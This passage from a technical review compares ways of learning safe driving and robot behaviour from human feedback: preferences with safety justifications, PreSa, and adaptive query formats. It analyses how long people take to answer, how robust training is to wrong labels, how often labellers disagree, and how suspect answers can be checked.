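Neither the four studies nor the DROPJ study compares a learned constraint with a reward trained on justified preferences. The closest test is a small one by Gong and colleagues, who collected human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People gave task preferences, safety labels and "general preferences" that took both progress and safety into account. They gave each type of feedback in a separate session so that one type would not influence another. The researchers trained PreSa on the task preferences and safety labels, and trained an unconstrained policy on the general preferences. Human evaluators then judged the drives without knowing which method had produced them.

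| Method | Safe drives, intersection | Safe drives, U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% |
| General preferences | 80% | 73% |
| Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% |

PreSa also did best on task completion, but the evaluation was small, with ten drives for each of three training runs. If that means 30 drives per task, PreSa had 51 safe drives out of 60 and the policy trained on general preferences had 46, a difference of little more than one standard error. PreSa also learned from more answers, since each pair came with two safety labels as well as a preference. The test suggests that asking about safety separately may help, but it doesn't show how a constraint would compare with DROPJ's graded labels, because the general preferences came without reasons.

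Reusing DROPJ's existing answers for such a comparison could put the constraint at a disadvantage, because they don't show which of two unsafe clips made better progress. Gong and colleagues tried something similar by removing every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe, including pairs in which both were. On BulletGym, PreSa's average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05, and its cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. Part of this decline in performance may come from having fewer pairs, since most segments in several of these tasks were unsafe.

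A fairer experiment would have people judge which clip in every pair makes better progress and whether each clip is safe. If people choose between two safe clips mainly by progress, as they mostly did in the standard driving game, a program could derive DROPJ's labels from these answers, and both methods could learn from the same human feedback.

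## Human effort and wrong answers

A fair comparison between forms of feedback has to count the person's time, because a hundred answers of one kind can take much longer than a hundred of another. It also has to allow for mistakes, which a program answering from a known reward doesn't make unless somebody builds them in. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured both answering time and mistakes in their simulated driving study, where people gave all the feedback.

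### Seconds per answer and minutes per trained car

The table gives the average time per answer and the number of queries used to train the best model of each kind. The last two rows come from the harder game, and their totals are the average time multiplied by the number of queries.

| What the person gives | Seconds per answer | Queries | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for one step, clips from an optimiser (ReQueST) | 1.66 | 3,675 | 102 |
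| Label for one step, clips from a driver (DROS) | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 |
| Preference without ties (DROP) | 7.09 | 500 | 59 |
| Preference with ties (DROPe) | 7.36 | 500 | 62 |
| Preference with ties and a safety justification (DROPJ) | 7.88 | 500 | 66 |
| Preference with a named danger, potholes added | 8.66 | 1,000 | 144 |
| Preference with a named danger, potholes and cars added | 9.07 | 1,500 | 227 |

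Labelling one step takes less than a quarter of the time of giving a preference, but a preference covers two twenty-step clips, so it takes only 0.18 seconds per step. DROS needed about as many minutes of feedback as plain preferences to reach its best model, and that model earned a lower return.

Giving a preference with a justification took 0.52 seconds, or 7%, longer than giving a preference with ties. In the time that 500 justified preferences took, the person could have given about 535 preferences with ties, but the 35 extra answers would probably not have made up the difference in safety. With justifications, the share of steps the car spent on the grass reached its minimum after about 300 queries, or 39 minutes. The car trained on preferences with ties still spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass after about an hour of feedback.

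Justifications add little time partly because of the mix of clips. Of the 600 pairs given to two people, at least one of them answered 428, and 325 of those included an unsafe clip. About three quarters of the answered pairs therefore needed two quick safety answers but no preference answer. With recordings from careful drivers, most pairs would need all three answers, and justifications might take longer.

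Individual times had standard deviations of five to eight seconds, so by a rough calculation the 0.52-second difference is only about one and a half standard errors. A second person's times also support the difference, at 7.48 seconds with ties and 8.09 with justifications.

Skipped pairs increase the time a person spends per usable label. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 pairs. The 500 queries seem to include skipped pairs, since part of the increase in the harder game made up for skips. At the same rate, 500 queries would give at most about 360 usable labels, and each would take at least 11 seconds if skipping is as slow as answering. If ties aren't allowed, the person also has to skip every pair they would call equal. Allowing ties adds 0.27 seconds per question but turns some of those skipped pairs into training data.

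In the grid-world study of JPAL-HA, where people compare single moves, Kazantzidis and colleagues estimated 5.9 seconds per query. They based this on the fastest participant, who took 2 minutes and 40 seconds for 27 queries, assuming that most people could match this with practice. The average time on the computer was 3 minutes and 45 seconds, or 8.3 seconds per query over 27 queries. With the physical robot it would be 11.3 seconds per query, which presumably includes waiting for the robot to move. Questions about single moves are therefore not clearly quicker to answer than questions about two clips.

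### The time that simulated labellers hide

A simulated labeller answers instantly, so researchers who use one can treat 20,000 queries as a minor detail. Li and colleagues used that many to learn a safety constraint, and Gong and colleagues used 10,000 pairs per task. At 7.88 seconds per answer, a person would need about 44 hours to label Li and colleagues' queries and 22 hours for each of Gong and colleagues' tasks. The 44-hour estimate is probably far too low, because Li and colleagues' trajectories could be 1,000 steps long instead of twenty.

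Testing with simulated users can also hide waiting time. Reddy and Dragan originally evaluated ReQueST this way, including on the driving game. Waiting for new clips is no burden to a program, but the person in the later driving study faced a four-hour wait.

Karalus's study of marked moments has a similar gap, because his program marked the decisive steps in 700 pairs of clips without any human effort. A person would have to find those steps after choosing a clip, probably by replaying it, and this could take longer than making the choice. If marking the steps made each query take 50% longer, a method that needed a third fewer queries would save no time.

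### Wrong answers about progress and about danger

To test the effect of mistakes, Kazantzidis and colleagues changed some of the answers used to train their best models. They treated critical pairs, in which at least one car enters an unsafe state, separately from non-critical pairs, in which both cars stay on the road.

The first test changed 60% of the answers about non-critical pairs, using the same pairs for all three preference methods. Return and safety fell sharply for the cars trained with plain preferences. The car trained with justifications lost less return, and its grass rate stayed near the minimum.

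The researchers attribute this to the range of the labels. With the usual weights, an answer about two safe clips produces a label between 0.25 and 0.75, so reversing the answer moves the label by 0.5, compared with 1 for plain preferences. If the model already gives the better clip a probability of 95%, a wrong label of 0 pushes that probability down with a slope of 0.95, and a wrong label of 0.25 does so with a slope of 0.70. More importantly, the labels of 0 and 1 that separate safe clips from unsafe ones stay correct, and the reward gap between those clips stays larger.

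The researchers changed 60% of the answers for non-critical pairs. If these pairs made up about a quarter of the answers, as in the set of 600, that is roughly 14% of all answers. The protection depends on the person judging safety correctly. If they mistake one of two safe clips for an unsafe one, the pair becomes critical and the wrong label has full strength.

Mistakes about critical pairs did much more damage. With justifications, the grass rate was somewhat resistant to errors when up to 10% of the critical answers were wrong, but the car failed after 15%, which by the same estimate is only about 11% of all answers. The cars trained with plain preferences also failed.

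A calculation that the researchers do not give shows why so few errors are enough. Suppose a share e of the safety answers is reversed at random and the rest have a label of 1. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so over many similar pairs the model learns as if every label were 1 − e.

| Safety answers reversed | Equivalent label | Reward gap that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | No finite gap |
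| 5% | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.10 |

When 25% of safety answers are reversed, the equivalent label is the same as the default one, so safety no longer has priority over progress. The driving results suggest that problems start at a lower error rate. When the researchers set the safety weight to 0.9 and the default weight to 0.75, which in this simplified account gives the same training signal as reversing 10% of safety answers, the car spent 11.7% of its steps on the grass.

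The calculation also suggests why justified training withstood wrong answers for longer. With plain preferences, errors in safety answers lower the equivalent safety label to 0.9 while answers about progress keep a label of 1, so progress has the higher priority. That combination of weights led to a grass rate of 19.2% in the earlier experiment.

The match is only approximate. Some critical pairs contain two unsafe clips and have a label of 0.5, and a network can partly memorise individual pairs instead of averaging over them. The tests also used random errors, which tend to cancel when there are enough answers. If a person always misses brief contact with the kerb, more of their answers would only reinforce that error in the model.

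### Where two people disagreed

The comparison of 600 pairs gives some idea of how often real answers differ. Both people knew the instructions well but were free to judge debatable cases for themselves.

| Pairs | Same answer | Different answers | Only one person skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (325) | 287 | 6 | 32 |
| Non-critical (103) | 75 | 22 | 6 |

Excluding skipped pairs, they disagreed on 2% of the critical pairs and 23% of the non-critical ones. The difference makes sense because grass under a wheel is visible, while the better of two safe drives is partly a matter of taste. It also suits justified training, which tolerates disagreement on non-critical pairs much better.

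The skip button helps keep the first figure low. If the 32 pairs that only one person skipped are included, the two people did not give the same answer on 12% of the critical pairs. Some of those skips could have become errors if people had been required to answer. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two people can make the same mistake.

Many of the disputed clips were borderline. In some, the car veered slightly towards the grass and quickly corrected, or took a bend close to the kerb. The second person called most of these clips safe, while the first called them unsafe or skipped them. The car trained on the second person's answers stayed off the grass but approached the edge of the road slightly more often. A small, consistent difference in judgement can therefore affect the agent's behaviour without changing its measured safety.

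None of this shows whether a stated reason was the real reason for a choice. This is hardly an issue with a single danger, because the program works out the reason from the two safety answers. In the harder game, a person might name a pothole as the reason for rejecting a clip but have preferred the other clip anyway because its car went further. A researcher could test this by removing the pothole from the clip and asking again. If the person still made the same choice, the pothole was not decisive. Kazantzidis and colleagues didn't run such a test. A mistaken reason would probably do limited harm in their method, since the chosen clip was still the safer one. It would matter more in methods that use a named feature or marked moment to decide what the reward depends on.

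### Checking suspect answers

Kazantzidis and colleagues also tried to catch mistakes while a person is answering:

1. Train several reward models on an initial set of answers that contains no errors.
2. For each new pair, have every model predict the probability that the person prefers the first clip.
3. Calculate the average of the predictions and their standard deviation, which shows how much the models disagree.
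4. Accept the answer if its label is close to the average and the standard deviation is small. Otherwise, ask the person to check it.

Suppose three models predict 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 for a pair in which only the second car touches the grass. The average is 0.97 and the standard deviation is about 0.02. A label of 1 differs from the average by 0.03, so the program accepts it if both thresholds are 0.1. If the person had mixed up the clips, the label would be 0 and the difference 0.97, and the program would prompt them again.

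The researchers tested this only after the main experiments, by deliberately corrupting some answers. Thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1 caught debatable pairs without requiring too many checks, and much looser thresholds were enough to catch obvious mistakes. The researchers call the test preliminary and give no rates for missed errors or false alarms.

Very tight thresholds could also flag correct answers. In the earlier example of three safe clips that cover three, five and seven tiles, the best possible model predicts a probability of 0.82 for the longest drive over the shortest, but the label is 0.75. A threshold of 0.05 would flag this answer every time. New dangers would also cause false alarms, because models trained without potholes can't predict how a person will judge one. Confirming a correct answer takes a few seconds, which is a minor burden unless the person starts to doubt correct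 answers. A consistent mistake in the initial set is a worse problem, because the models learn it and later answers that repeat it aren't flagged.

### Choosing the question and its form

The number of mistakes also depends on which questions a program asks. Many methods pick the question whose answer they can predict least well, and this may be a borderline case that the person finds hard too. Landolfi, Losey and Sadigh therefore weigh the robot's uncertainty against the person's, so that the robot favours informative questions that are easy to answer. Their method also determines when further questions have become redundant or too burdensome.

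The form of the question can vary as well. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let a robot choose both where to ask and what kind of answer to request. The robot already knows its task but not which actions cause harm, such as breaking a vase. It learns to predict no harm, mild harm or severe harm, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. The main formats are:

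| Format | What the person does | What the robot records |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action | A rejected action is severely harmful |
| Correction | Steps in and shows a better action | Every other action there is severely harmful |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The other action is severely harmful |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action | The robot's own choice is severely harmful if it differs |

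Approvals and corrections also have longer versions, in which the person says whether the harm is mild or severe.

These rules can produce a wrong label even when the person answers correctly. If both actions in a ranking are safe, the person has to pick one at random, and the robot records the other as severely harmful. A safety justification would prevent this error by showing that neither action was dangerous.

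The robot first looks for critical states, which here means states where it has most to learn. It groups states with similar features, such as grass with puddles and grass without. After each round of answers, it measures how far the recorded harm p differs from its earlier prediction q, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum of p × ln(p / q)

Suppose the robot can take four actions in a state and predicts that 98% of actions there are harmless, 1% mildly harmful and 1% severely harmful. The person's answers show that one action is severely harmful and the other three are harmless. The divergence between the answers and the prediction is 0.75 ln(0.75/0.98) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.01) = 0.60. The robot averages this divergence over the states it asked about in each group and asks more questions in groups with higher averages. If three groups have averages of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05,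 the robot splits the next 16 questions 12, 3 and 1.

The robot then chooses one format for the whole round. A format's score rises with the information it is expected to provide and with the chance that the person will answer in that form, and falls with the effort involved. Rarely used formats get a bonus so that the robot doesn't settle on one too early. The process ends when the question budget runs out. A later version can also stop once the predictions match the answers closely enough.

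With simulated answers, corrections alone reduced harm after relatively few questions, but corrections need constant supervision. The best order of formats varied by task, with demonstrations working better before corrections in a box-pushing task and after them in a task with vases. Anand and Saisubramanian argue that nobody could reliably choose the best order in advance.

The later version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), includes a study in which 30 people taught a robot arm to deliver two objects without hitting obstacles. They first practised four feedback formats and rated how much effort each took and how likely they were to answer in that format. On a workload scale from 1 to 7, approvals averaged 2.11 and demonstrations 2.62, the only significant difference between formats. Each person then used four methods.

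| Method | Average penalty for harm | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses both states and formats | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Chooses formats, random states | 11.55 | 2.26 |
| Chooses states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Earlier method that chooses formats by the person's estimated reliability | 5.00 | 2.64 |

Choosing both states and formats clearly helped, since dropping either choice more than doubled the penalty. The evidence of an advantage over the earlier method is weak, because the difference is only about one standard error. The evidence for a lighter workload is also weak, because the only significant difference in workload was between the version with random states and the earlier method.

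Neither version included preferences with justifications. Adaptive choice is most useful when feedback formats take very different amounts of effort, such as clicking and physically moving a robot arm. In the driving study, giving a justification took about half a second, so a program that asked for one only near danger would save little time. It could save more time by choosing better pairs of clips. The method would first need adapting because it works on separate, countable states, and driving is continuous.

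It also assumes that every answer is accurate, and the 2026 study names biased feedback as an open problem. A wrong answer that contradicts the robot's prediction raises the divergence, so the robot asks more questions about similar states. The ensemble check treats such a contradiction as a possible mistake by the person. A robot that used both ideas could have the person confirm a surprising answer before asking more questions about that part of the task.
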